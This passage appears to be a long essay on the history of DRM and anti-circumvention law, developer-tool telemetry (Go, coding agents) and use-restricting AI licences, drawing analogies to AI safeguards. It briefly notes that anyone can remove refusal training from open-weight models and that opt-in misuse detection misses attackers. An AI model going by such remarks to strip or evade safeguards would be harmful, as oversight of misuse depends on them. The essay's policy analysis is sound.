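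The same arithmetic also shows when weak protection can work. Divide the million people into 1,000 groups of 1,000 that never exchange files, with the skilled people scattered at random. The chance that a group contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095.

About 95 groups get the film, so it reaches 95,000 people instead of a million. Biddle and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they say that even a weak lock is highly effective among isolated groups. They therefore thought the ease of finding and sharing copies might matter more than the details of the lock.

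They also distinguished between systems by how far a single break spreads. In a "break once, break everywhere" system, what someone learns from breaking one player can be used to break all the others. CSS was their example, since DeCSS worked on other people's discs as well as Johansen's. In a stronger design, each player would need a fresh attack. That would protect the other players, but not a film already copied from the first one.

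Although they worked for a company that sold DRM, they expected sellers to do better by competing on price and convenience than by adding locks. A locked song is less useful than a pirated copy, so a shop that adds locks makes its own product worse. They limited the argument to mass-market goods and excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. They also noted that DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", even though anyone could download the program that unlocked them.

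### Section 1201

Congress had tried to deal with the first break by making it illegal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 added section 1201 to US copyright law, and the text is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. It contains three main bans:

- getting around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work
- making or distributing tools designed mainly to get around such access controls
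- making or distributing tools designed mainly to get around measures that protect the copyright owner's rights, such as limits on copying.

There is no matching ban on the act of getting around a copying limit. A customer might therefore be free to make a copy, but nobody can legally sell or give her the program she would need.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular kinds of work from the ban on getting around access controls, but cannot lift the bans on tools for doing so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns against these bans, gives the example of Seth Finkelstein in *Unintended Consequences*. Finkelstein studied programs that block websites and won exemptions in 2000 and 2003 to examine them, but he still could not distribute software that would let others repeat his work.

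The section also has permanent but conditional exceptions for research. A person studying encryption must have obtained the work lawfully and first made a good-faith effort to get permission. A person testing a computer's security needs authorisation from its owner or operator. A company has little reason to cooperate with either kind of research if its product is likely to fail the test.

### The threat to Edward Felten

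In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an alliance of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack its proposed protections. Several of these protections placed an inaudible marker in a recording so that players could recognise protected music. The Princeton computer scientist Felten and colleagues at Princeton, Rice and Xerox removed the markers. Reviewers accepted their paper on the work for a conference in April 2001.

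Two weeks before the conference, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America who was also secretary of the SDMI Foundation. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) accepted that the team seemed to want to stop SDMI from deploying a flawed system. But one of the markers was already in commercial use, and he warned that publication could expose the researchers to action under the DMCA. He urged them to withdraw the paper and make sure copies were destroyed. He also sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel and to the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the conference's programme chair worked.

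On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the conference that the team was withdrawing because SDMI, the recording industry association and a watermarking company had threatened to sue, and the team would not expose its employers and the organisers to litigation. The team then sued, and published the work that August. A judge dismissed the case in November. According to EFF, the team decided not to appeal because the government and the industry had assured them the threats were ill-conceived and would not recur.

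Felten's retreat left the law unsettled, as did the July 2001 arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer sold software that removed restrictions from electronic books. He spent several weeks in jail, and a jury acquitted his employer in December 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* noted that neither incident had produced a definitive court interpretation of the act. This may have been worse for cautious researchers than losing, since nobody could say what was allowed. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson found a major flaw in an Intel video encryption system but declined to publish it because he often travelled to the United States.

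The EFF's catalogue includes many more such cases. The EFF chose them to make a point, so they cannot show how much research went ahead undisturbed. Several companies also dropped their threats after press coverage. But the people threatened included academics with no interest in free music, and these threats gave opponents of DRM allies they would not otherwise have had.

In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 so that they could test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused that October, after the Copyright Office advised that the main obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

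### Sony BMG's hidden software

On 31 October 2005, software engineer Mark Russinovich reported finding a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence, on his computer. It came from a music CD by Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company. The rootkit hid a copy-protection program called XCP and could also hide other people's malicious software.

Researchers soon found more problems with XCP and with MediaMax, a second system that Sony BMG used. Halderman and Felten showed in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that MediaMax installed files before asking customers to accept the licence and left them there if they refused. Both programs sent information about customers' listening back to the companies, and neither came with an uninstaller. The removal tools that the company later supplied opened new security holes.

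Halderman and Felten cite figures from a lawsuit that put XCP on 4.7 million discs and MediaMax on more than 20 million. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* gives a total of 12.6 million for both, but it covers only discs made between January and November 2005, and MediaMax was in use before that.

In 2003, the makers of MediaMax threatened to sue J. Alex Halderman, then a Princeton graduate student, for showing how easily a listener could stop an earlier version from loading. He also discovered security flaws in Sony BMG's discs before Russinovich's report, but according to the EFF he waited several weeks to disclose them while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Section 1201 has an exception for people who disable secret data collection, but it covers only the act of disabling it, so it would have been little help to someone who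 wanted to publish.

Software flaws rarely make the public angry, but Halderman and Felten offer reasons why these did. Nobody expects a music CD to contain a program, or needs one that does. The worst features were also deliberate, and customers who would have forgiven a mistake did not forgive a decision to hide things from them. Any control on the user's own machine raises a further problem, because to defend a computer against viruses, its owner has to know what is running on it and be able to remove it. XCP could work only if the owner didn't know it was there or couldn't remove it.

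Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs. In December 2006 it agreed to pay 40 states $4.25 million (Arizona Attorney General, 2006), and a month later it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). "Consumers' computers belong to them," the chairman said in the FTC's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*. The FTC settlement let Sony BMG keep limiting copies if the packaging disclosed the limits and customers consented before anything was installed. Anthropic reached a similar compromise over Claude Fable 5 in 2026, when it kept its restriction on frontier AI research but stopped hiding it.

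### A number on 36,000 pages

Blu-ray and HD DVD, the discs that followed DVD, used a newer copy-protection system called AACS. In early 2007 someone published a sixteen-byte key that could unlock most existing discs. AACS LA, which ran the system, demanded the key's removal, sending letters to Google and others in mid-April, according to The Signpost's *The key to Wikipedia* (2007).

Digg, a site where users recommended web pages to one another, also received a demand, and its staff began deleting posts that linked to the key. Felten described the users' revolt in Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*. They filled the site with the key until its founder, Kevin Rose, announced on the evening of 1 May that he would stop deleting it, even if he lost the company as a result. By the next day Google listed 36,000 pages containing the key, most only a few days old, according to Boing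 Boing's *Digg users revolt over AACS key* (2007).

Unlike CSS, AACS let its operators revoke a stolen key so that it could not decrypt new discs. They did so, but hackers published a replacement within weeks, and the old key still worked on discs already sold.

Few of the people who posted the number could have copied a disc with it, and most probably never tried. The letters prompted them to post it because they objected to the idea that a company could forbid them to write down a number, not because they wanted convenience or money. Unlike Rose, they had little to lose, since posting took a few seconds and so many others were doing it. Their posts are therefore weak evidence of what any one of them would have given up for the principle.

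### GPLv3 and locked devices

Free-software developers could use their own licences to respond to DRM. TiVo, a maker of television recorders, built its machines on Linux and published its changes to the code, as the licence required. Owners could study and change the code, but the recorder checked its software at startup and would not run a modified version. Richard Stallman called this "tivoization".

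In 2007, the Free Software Foundation closed this gap for consumer products with version 3 of its main licence, the GNU General Public License (GPLv3). It requires sellers to give buyers any keys they need to run a modified version of the software. The rule does not cover equipment made for businesses, or products whose software nobody, including the manufacturer, can change after sale.

The manufacturer does not have to keep supporting a modified device. A network's operator may refuse to connect a device if the changes to it seriously harm the network's operation or break its communication rules. So even the strictest opponents of locked devices accepted that the operator of a shared service may turn a modified machine away. The distinction between a user's own device and a shared service is close to the one between a filter on a user's own computer and a check on an AI company's server.

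Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, disliked the clause and kept Linux on version 2 of the licence. He thought TiVo had met its obligations by publishing its code, and that a company may decide what its own hardware will run. The clause also led some manufacturers to stop using software released under the new licence. Apple kept shipping a 2007 version of a standard command-line program, the last before that program's developers adopted GPLv3, and in 2019 made a program with a different licence the default on new Macs.

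### Music shops drop it and streaming keeps it

Online music shops tested the darknet paper's advice. In February 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, pointed out that record companies had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs online in the previous year and more than 20 billion unlocked ones on CD. Locking the online songs therefore protected very little. The labels also had their own reason to give up DRM, because Apple's locked songs played only on Apple's devices and tied customers to its shop. By 2009 the largest shops, including Apple's, sold music without DRM.

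The four major labels removed DRM at different times, which allowed Laurina Zhang, a business researcher, to estimate how the removal affected sales. In a 2018 paper, she found that digital sales rose by about 10% when labels dropped DRM. Sales of less popular albums rose much more, while sales of best-sellers didn't rise at all, which suggests that sharing helped listeners discover music.

Subscription services kept DRM and met much less resistance. Spotify and Netflix rent out access to a large catalogue and need a way to end that access when a customer stops paying. Subscribers don't expect to lend a film to a friend or still have it in ten years, so DRM takes away little that they thought they had bought, and it runs without their noticing. The technology was much the same as what shops had dropped, which suggests that many customers had disliked losing control of their purchases more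 than they disliked encryption.

### The vote on web video

Web browsers were a harder case because many of their developers belong to the free-software tradition. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a standard way for web pages to play copy-protected video through the browser. A separate module, whose code is usually secret, decrypts the video.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, disliked the system but adopted it anyway. In May 2014 it said that people who could not watch films in Firefox would switch browsers. It ran the module in a sandbox with little access to the rest of the computer, and let users switch it off. Refusing would have lost Mozilla users without denying the studios anything. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* reports that all the major browsers had EME by 2016.

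The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, still had to decide whether to endorse EME. The Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports the cryptocurrency platform Vitalik Buterin co-founded, filed a formal objection in April 2017, arguing that EME "inhibits the Open Web". The EFF also opposed EME but offered a compromise in which W3C members would sign a covenant protecting security researchers and others from lawsuits over the locks. By this stage, the EFF mainly feared that section 1201 could make reporting an ordinary browser bug legally risky.

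Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and the consortium's director, approved the standard on 6 July without a covenant. InfoQ (2017) reported that he thought EME was better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the other platforms on which they would watch films. The EFF appealed, which no member had done before, according to Doctorow in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017). It complained that nobody had put the covenant to the members.

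W3C reported 108 votes for the standard, 57 against and 20 abstentions. The 58.4% that Doctorow quotes counts the abstentions; without them, support was about 65%. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day. In its letter, which LWN's *EME is now a W3C recommendation* quotes, the EFF described the outcome as a "legally unauditable attack-surface" in browsers that billions of people use.

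Norms favored the opponents, and a third of the members who took a position agreed with them. But most people's browsers already contained the feature they were voting on, and there is little sign that users left any browser because of it.

### What a few weeks are worth

PC games provide the best evidence that copy protection can pay for itself. Many publishers use a system called Denuvo, which hackers must defeat separately in each game. Once they do, anyone can play a pirated copy of that game, but the next release is still protected.

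William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the cost of these cracks by comparing games that hackers cracked early with games that went uncracked for longer. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that he studied 86 games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely reveal weekly sales, so he estimated them from user reviews and player numbers.

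A crack in a game's first week cost about 20% of revenue, and one after six weeks about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. A crack after twelve weeks cost almost nothing, because most buyers had already bought the game. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, delaying the crack from the first week to the sixth would save about $1.5 million. Slashdot puts the overall average loss at 19%, while heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

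The comparison would be misleading if hackers cracked the most popular games first, but Volckmann found that more expensive and better-reviewed games were not cracked any faster, which makes this less of a concern. A larger limitation is that every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can estimate what a crack costs but not how many customers refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo. RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* points to research at a Dutch business school suggesting that players rate such games lower, although a lower rating does not always mean a lost sale. Volckmann suggests that publishers could remove Denuvo after about twelve weeks, which would please its critics at very little cost.

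### Leaked films and leaked capabilities

Opponents of DRM conclude from this history that protection on the user's own machine fails, and that the law behind it burdens researchers and paying customers. Game publishers conclude that protection can be worth buying even if it is eventually cracked. The Denuvo figures are good evidence against the slogan that DRM never works, but they come from a business that earns most of its money within a few weeks of a game's release, and Zhang's results for music point the other way.

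Open-weight AI models share DRM's design problem, since one person can remove the refusal training and upload the result for everyone else. Hosted models largely avoid this problem because the company keeps the model and sends users only its answers, whereas Netflix has to send viewers the film itself, encrypted or not.

Piracy and AI misuse also cause different kinds of harm. A studio loses a little money with each pirated copy, so a lock that stops nine pirates in ten prevents most of the loss. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, nearly all of the million people who downloaded it would be harmless, but a safeguard that stopped nine would-be attackers in ten might not be enough, because even one attack could do great harm. However, a pirated film is ready to watch once downloaded, while an attacker with an unrestricted model would still need materials, practical skill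 and time, so a million downloads would not mean a million people able to do harm.

Delay is also harder to value for AI safeguards than for games. A crack that appears twelve weeks after a game's release costs the publisher almost nothing, but a dangerous AI capability may be just as dangerous a year later. A few extra weeks would help only if somebody used them, for example to repair the software that a model had learned to attack. After that, the developer could not recall copies of the model the way Sony BMG recalled its CDs.

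## Usage reporting in developer tools

Unlike Sony BMG, most software makers that collect data from their users' machines want to find out which features people use and what crashes. This usage data, which a program reports to its maker, is called telemetry. It takes almost none of the user's time or money, so people who object usually do so on principle. That makes it a clearer test of developers' norms than copy protection, which also inconveniences them.

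### Russ Cox's design for Go

Go is an open-source programming language that Google engineers created and still largely run. In February 2023 Russ Cox, who led the project, suggested adding telemetry to Go's toolchain, the programs that turn Go code into working software. Programs that people wrote in Go would not report anything. Cox called the design "transparent telemetry" and described it in *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, a public discussion on GitHub:

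1. The tools count events, such as crashes, in a file on the developer's computer.
2. Once a week they add up the counts, without recording when each event happened or in what order.
3. A few times a year they download a public list of the counts the Go team wants. The team decides in public what goes on the list, and a tamper-evident log makes it hard to send one user a different list from everyone else's.
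4. The tools decide at random whether to send that week's report. A report has no identifier for the user or the machine, and the server does not record the internet address it came from.
5. The Go team publishes all the data it receives.

Collection would be on by default, and users could switch it off permanently.

### Why 16,600 reports are enough

The fourth step relies on a standard result about sampling, which Cox's blog explained in *The Magic of Sampling, and its Limitations* (2023). Suppose a fraction p of all installations use some feature, and n installations chosen at random send a report. The margin of error m is

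m = z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, its value when p is one half. Using that worst case, an estimate within 1 percentage point needs

n = z² × 0.25 / m² = 2.576² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 16,600 reports.

The formula does not include the total number of installations, so the more installations there are, the less often each has to report. If Go has two million installations, each has to report only about once every 120 weeks.

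An opt-in system with only 100,000 participants would need each of them to report about every six weeks to give the same accuracy. Cox (2023), in *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*, therefore called an opt-in system "fundamentally more invasive" for each participating machine.

### The objection to collection by default

Cox locked the discussion on 10 February, after 506 comments, because it was going in circles. Many commenters did not dispute the details of the design. One wrote that what he did on his computer was "not, by default, ever any of your business", however useful, legal or well built the system might be. Others distrusted Google. One had avoided Go for years because of the company, then let friends persuade him to try it, and now felt "a little bit sold out".

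A more careful commenter, who said he had no stake in the matter, fully trusted the current Go team but not necessarily its successors. Once a tool contacts a server, its users have to keep checking whether the policy on what it sends has changed.

Cox replied that this slippery slope does not exist, because anyone adding invasive telemetry would have to change the public source code and release a new version, whether or not harmless telemetry was already there. That is true of the code, but people may notice a first connection to Google more readily than the fortieth item on a list. Cox also accepted a version of the argument himself, worrying that if Go collected data by default, less careful projects would cite it to justify doing the same.

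Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer and former Google employee who had suggested improvements to the design, was frustrated that critics ignored the design. Slashdot's *Google's Go May Add Telemetry That's On by Default* quotes his complaint that nobody had explained why publishing any of this data could be a problem. Cox did hear one explanation. If a company was known to be the only user of an obscure configuration, an outsider might identify its reports and learn what else it used. Cox could not think how anyone would exploit that, but he did not dismiss the concern.

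On 24 February Cox changed the design to opt-in. Several people had told him that this was the first telemetry they would choose to turn on, but that they would turn it off if it were on by default. The data would have been the same either way, so these people cared about who made the decision. This is some of the clearest evidence of a norm in any of the older disputes, although it is based only on what people said they would do.

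### What shipped, and who took part

The Go team accepted the revised proposal in April 2023. Go's tools now keep counts on the user's computer by default and upload them only if the user agrees. The team added telemetry first to gopls, a program that provides Go support in code editors, in October 2023, and then to the main toolchain with Go 1.23 in August 2024.

Cox had said he would be happy if 10% of users opted in and thrilled with 20%, though he had heard that rates could be as low as a few percent. About 100 people turned on uploading after the first release, according to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*. The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. When the prompt had reached 5% of the extension's users, about 1,800 machines were taking part each week. The formula above gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for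 100 reports and about 3 for 1,800.

Nobody knows what share of users opted in, because no data is sent from the machines of users who decline. Go's developers noted this when they began counting how many people accepted the prompt. By a rough calculation, 20 × 1,800 = 36,000 machines would have been taking part if the prompt had reached every user of the extension with the same result. That is more than twice the number needed for the statistics, but only about 1% of the three million installations Cox assumed in his examples.

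### Why a large sample can still mislead

The sampling formula assumes that every installation is equally likely to report. Opt-in breaks this assumption, and a larger sample does not repair it.

Suppose a million developers use a language, and 400,000 of them work in editor A. Editor A shows a prompt and 10% of its users opt in, while only 2% of the other 600,000 developers find the setting and turn it on. The sample then contains 40,000 users of editor A and 12,000 others, so editor A appears to have 77% of the market when its true share is 40%. The estimate is 37 points too high, even though the margin of error calculated from 52,000 reports is less than 1 point.

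The first volunteers to share Go usage data sent almost none from Windows machines, and a prompt in VS Code then skewed the sample toward people who use that editor. According to Go's documentation, volunteers are likely to be more experienced than average, and the sample is likely to become more skewed as it ages because people have to opt in again whenever they replace their computers.

Pollsters correct for unrepresentative samples by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and Go's accepted proposal mentions the same remedy. If an independent survey shows that editor A has 40% of users, but it accounts for a larger share of the reports, the team can give each of those reports less weight. This works only for differences that somebody has measured, and a survey can't easily correct for volunteers' greater patience with software or greater trust in Google.

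Even compulsory reporting would have some bias. In *Go and telemetry* (2023), a thread on the Go developers' mailing list, one programmer said that he built his project constantly on one type of computer, while people on other types built it three or four times a year. Telemetry would be much more likely to record his builds than theirs, so those other types of computer would look less used than they were.

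Cox argued that some data is almost always better than none. If 10,000 machines that report data all work properly, he wrote, a problem is very unlikely to affect even 5% of all machines. This holds only if the reporting machines resemble the rest. In the first months of gopls telemetry, a fault that occurred only on Windows could have affected far more than 5% of users without appearing in the data.

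Finding bugs is easier than estimating proportions, because a single report can reveal a bug. The gopls developers had marked many conditions in their code as impossible, and telemetry soon showed that some of them occurred. Many came from real faults, such as missing cross-references, that would mildly annoy a user without prompting a complaint. The opt-in system was therefore already working well for fixing bugs while its sample was still too small and skewed to show how people used Go. It was still publishing weekly charts in November 2026, according to Go's telemetry site.

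### GitLab, Audacity, Fedora and Debian

Four other open-source projects had similar arguments, or avoided them.

| Project | Sponsor | Default | Reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, a site and program for managing code (2019) | GitLab, the company | On | Customers objected within days | The company withdrew the plan and apologised |
| Audacity, an audio editor (2021) | Muse Group, its new owner | Off | Thousands of disapproving votes, then forks | Muse dropped the plan but added error reports and update checks |
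| Fedora Workstation, a version of Linux (2023) | A team at Red Hat | On, after a screen showing the switch | Long and mostly hostile debate | The team came back in 2024 with an opt-in plan |
| Debian, another version of Linux (since the late 1990s) | Volunteers | Off | Very little | The survey is still running |

GitLab's plan was the most aggressive. It would have added tracking code from an outside company and locked people out of the hosted service until they accepted new terms. Its finance chief argued in an internal discussion that the tracking should be neither opt-in nor opt-out: "It is a condition of using our product." Some customers said they could not allow outside tracking code on their systems. GitLab backed down, but with version 18.0 in 2025 it began collecting detailed usage data by default from customers who run the program on their own servers. These customers can opt out.

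Audacity is the best evidence that asking for consent is not enough to make users accept telemetry, because its developers proposed making it opt-in from the start. But Muse Group had announced its purchase of Audacity only days before, and the data would have gone through Google and the Russian company Yandex. Muse gave up the plan within two weeks. In July it published a privacy policy that mentioned sharing data with law enforcement and told children under 13 not to use the program. Critics pointed out that Audacity's free-software licence does not allow an age restriction, and Muse later removed it. Several groups started forks, or separate versions built from Audacity's public code, but none came close to replacing the original.

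Fedora's proposal would have uploaded no data until the user had passed a setup screen with a switch for uploading, but the switch would have been on by default. The proposers thought that few people would opt in otherwise and that those who did would not be typical users. Their timing was poor because Red Hat had angered many Linux developers a few weeks earlier by restricting access to the source code of its commercial system.

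Ubuntu, a third version of Linux, had introduced a similar screen in 2018 with "yes" already selected, and its sponsor Canonical reported that 67% of users took part. Canonical could calculate this because a machine whose owner refused sent one message recording the refusal. The gap between 67% and Go's rate of about 1% is too wide to come from differences in privacy beliefs alone. Most people probably accept the option already selected on a screen and never look for a setting they haven't been shown.

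Debian's installer asks users whether they want to join a survey of which packages they use, and the default answer is no. Roughly 200,000 machines report, but Debian publishes no participation rate because it does not know how many installations exist. The survey collects a list of installed software, which is arguably more revealing than Go's counts. Syncthing, a file-sharing program, also asks first. It collects more than Cox proposed, according to a developer in the Syncthing forum thread *Telemetry in the go toolchain*. Neither project has had a revolt like Go's, so developers seem to care less about how much data is collected than about whether they are asked first.

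### Coding agents

Command-line coding agents are AI programs that read, write and run code on a developer's machine. Most of the main ones report usage by default:

- Claude Code sends performance figures and error reports when it connects directly to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that the performance figures include no code or file paths. Both kinds of reporting are normally off for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.
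- Codex sends what OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* calls a small amount of anonymous data on usage and health. One setting turns it off.
- Gemini CLI sends usage statistics unless the user opts out, according to Google's *Gemini CLI*. For individuals who sign in with a Google account, the same switch also controls whether Google may collect their prompts and code.

Turning off these reports does not keep prompts private, because a hosted model has to receive a prompt to answer it, and the provider may review it on its own servers. This may partly explain why defaults that caused an uproar in Go have drawn so little protest here, since developers who already send Anthropic pages of source code have little reason to worry about a report of how long an answer took.

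Opting out of usage reporting has occasionally made a tool less efficient. A bug in Claude Code gave people who disabled telemetry a five-minute cache instead of a one-hour one, so the agent had to reprocess old material more often. The Claude Code Changelog, a podcast, reported that a later release fixed the bug.

As a safeguard, Claude Code also sends Anthropic a site's name before the agent opens a web page, and Anthropic checks the name against a list of unsafe sites. This check runs whichever cloud the customer uses. The setting that blocks all "non-essential" traffic does not affect it, but users can turn it off separately. The check is easier to defend than the collection of product statistics because it protects the person whose data it sends.

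Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceXAI, caused much more anger in July 2026. A security researcher recorded its traffic and found that it was uploading all of a project's tracked code, including the full change history. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, according to Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*. The company said it had respected users' opt-outs. That could be true of the data it kept, but the setting's name gave users no reason to expect that their code would still be uploaded after they turned it off.

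SpaceXAI stopped retaining data by default on 12 July, promised to delete everything it had kept, and published the agent's source code (Willison, 2026). Publishing the code lets outsiders check what the program sends, but not what happens on the company's servers.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, met less opposition in April 2026 when it began collecting data from its command-line tool by default. It explained how to opt out and added a mode that prints each report without sending it (GitHub, 2026). The design collects more than Cox's did. A sample report in GitHub's documentation includes the exact command, the time and a device identifier. The company wanted to know how both people and AI agents use the tool. Techzine's *GitHub CLI now collects usage data by default* reported criticism that GitHub had introduced the change silently, but GitHub kept it.

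Some users avoided the change without doing anything. Benedikt Ritter's *gh* commit altered the version of the tool in Nix, a large collection of software packages, so that reporting is off unless a user turns it on. This is circumvention by a middleman, since a single volunteer reversed a company's default for everyone who installs the tool through Nix.

### Consent, visibility and trust

Developers accepted Debian's survey, which is opt-in and run by volunteers they already trusted. They accepted Go's system once it became opt-in. Audacity's plan was also opt-in, but they rejected it because they distrusted the new owner and the companies that would handle the data. Grok Build's main failure was not making its uploads visible to users, who learned about them from somebody else.

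These three conditions explain why some proposals met loud protest better than they explain why others succeeded quietly. In July 2025, Microsoft announced that its own build of Go would collect data by default (Adams, 2025, *Microsoft build of Go Telemetry*). The post drew two published comments, one from a user asking how to avoid the build and one from an employee explaining how. Microsoft was announcing a decision about a version that few people need, whereas Cox was asking for opinions on the version that nearly everybody uses. The size of a protest therefore depends partly on whether people are asked for their opinions, which gives a company that expects objections some incentive not to ask.

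Maintainers reply to these objections that they need usage data to maintain their tools well. Rickard, a former maintainer of large projects, writes in *Should OSS Projects Have Telemetry?* that a team without telemetry is "flying blind" because it can't tell how many people use a tool or whether the last release broke something. Cox argued that people don't file bug reports when software is just slow, and that surveys miss much of the variety in how people work. If only a few percent of users opt in, the team also risks building for enthusiasts and removing features that users who don't opt in depend on.

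Developers can reduce this problem without enrolling people by default. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send and where to* found that PyCharm, a code editor, makes new users choose between yes and no, with neither selected in advance. Cox had planned the same for Go's graphical installer. A forced choice reaches people who would never look for a setting, but maintainers still learn little about those who refuse.

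A maintainer making product decisions can often accept that gap. It would be much more damaging in a system meant to detect AI misuse, because anyone planning an attack would refuse to take part, leaving a sample almost entirely of people with nothing to hide.

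## Licences that forbid harmful uses of AI models

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with them, but can forbid harmful uses in the licence. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, which let anyone copy and alter a model for free but ban a list of uses. The volunteer initiative of the same name behind them argues that without such licences researchers face a moral dilemma, because publishing a model can mean giving up control over how others use it.

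### How the bans pass from one developer to the next

The version called OpenRAIL has two main parts, the first of which is a list of bans. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the language model BLOOM, forbade using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime or to spread provably false information in order to harm others. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion also bans using the generator to give medical advice, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

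The second part is a duty to pass on the list of banned uses. Suppose a developer downloads an OpenRAIL model, trains it further on recipes and sells the result. She may charge what she likes and keep her recipes secret, but her licence must repeat the bans. If a supermarket then distributes her model inside an app, its terms must repeat them too. Copyleft licences spread in the same way, but they pass on freedoms instead of restrictions. If somebody breaks a developer's terms, the developer can ask a court for damages or an order to stop.

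In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), several of whom belong to the RAIL initiative, sorted 77 clauses from licences that forbid harmful uses into 22 types. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only two banned work on military weapons. In a country that punishes criticism of the government, a dissident who used the model to write a critical leaflet would violate the licence's clause on lawbreaking as well as the law.

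Meta and Google wrote their own terms for their open-weight models, Llama and Gemma. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* made a separate policy on prohibited uses part of the agreement.

| Terms | Banned uses | What a redistributor must pass on | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL | A list in the licence | The same bans | None on commercial use |
| Llama 2 | A separate use policy | The same bans | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; nobody may use the output to improve a rival language model |
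| Gemma, before version 4 | A separate use policy | A copy of the agreement | Added terms must not conflict with Google's |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | The licence text and copyright notices | None on use |

The extra limits in Llama's licence protect Meta from competitors and have little to do with preventing harm. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its rule against using Llama to improve rival models, but began requiring developers to start the names of derived models with "Llama".

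### The free-software objection

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) published a statement calling RAIL nonfree and unethical. According to the summary in wxie's *RAIL* (2026), part of its argument is that a licence that bans some uses is nonfree by definition, because freedom zero allows any use, and the FSF considers nonfree licences unethical.

The statement also makes practical arguments, which Slashdot's April 2026 report quotes at length. RAIL does not require developers to release the training data, the settings or the source code, so a company can adopt it and keep power over its users. The FSF adds that the bans help companies market such models as ethical and can keep people from using a program for the common good. It would rather see public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and organisations with enough money to enforce them.

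The complaint about training data and source code is accurate, but it applies equally to the MIT and Apache licences, which the FSF accepts as free. The complaint is a reason to prefer copyleft, but it has little bearing on whether banning harmful uses is wrong.

Slashdot readers raised two other objections. One pointed out that the FSF also restricts conduct it considers harmful, such as selling devices that reject modified software. The FSF can answer that its conditions apply to people who distribute a program, while freedom zero protects people who run it. Another reader wrote that governments could use AI for surveillance or armed drones and do irreversible damage. The second objection is harder to answer with free-software principles, which were developed for compilers and text editors.

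Like the FSF, the Open Source Initiative rejects use restrictions. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires developers to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, though not always the data itself. Paris and colleagues report that many critics wanted the definition to require open data. The FSF wants complete training inputs. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) say the Initiative began work on the definition partly because licences with use restrictions were spreading. They accept that such licences contradict the four freedoms and argue only that developers should have the option of using them.

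### Did practitioners ask for this?

The RAIL authors say they are meeting a demand. For their 2024 paper, they interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such licences: two chief executives of start-ups, a research scientist and an AI director. One said that existing open-source licences "didn't perfectly match our mission". Another said that writing a licence would have taken resources the team did not have. According to the paper, a small team without a ready-made licence often has to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all.

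These interviews explain why some developers adopt RAIL, but all four developers interviewed had already adopted it. Nobody interviewed a developer who had considered RAIL and chosen Apache instead.

An online licence generator, launched by the RAIL initiative in March 2024, offers slightly better evidence of demand. It lets developers add optional bans to ten compulsory ones. People created 308 licences with it over the next 14 months, with little publicity. The most popular type also limited the work to research, which suggests that many users wanted to prevent commercial use as well as harm. Some demand clearly exists, but 308 is small compared with the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

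### More models, a smaller share

In September 2022 only 209 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24.0%, and RAIL was the second most common type after Apache.

Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion. Text-to-image models were the largest group under RAIL, and anyone who adapted Stable Diffusion had to keep its use restrictions. The 41,700 repositories therefore represent far fewer independent decisions to restrict use. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads.

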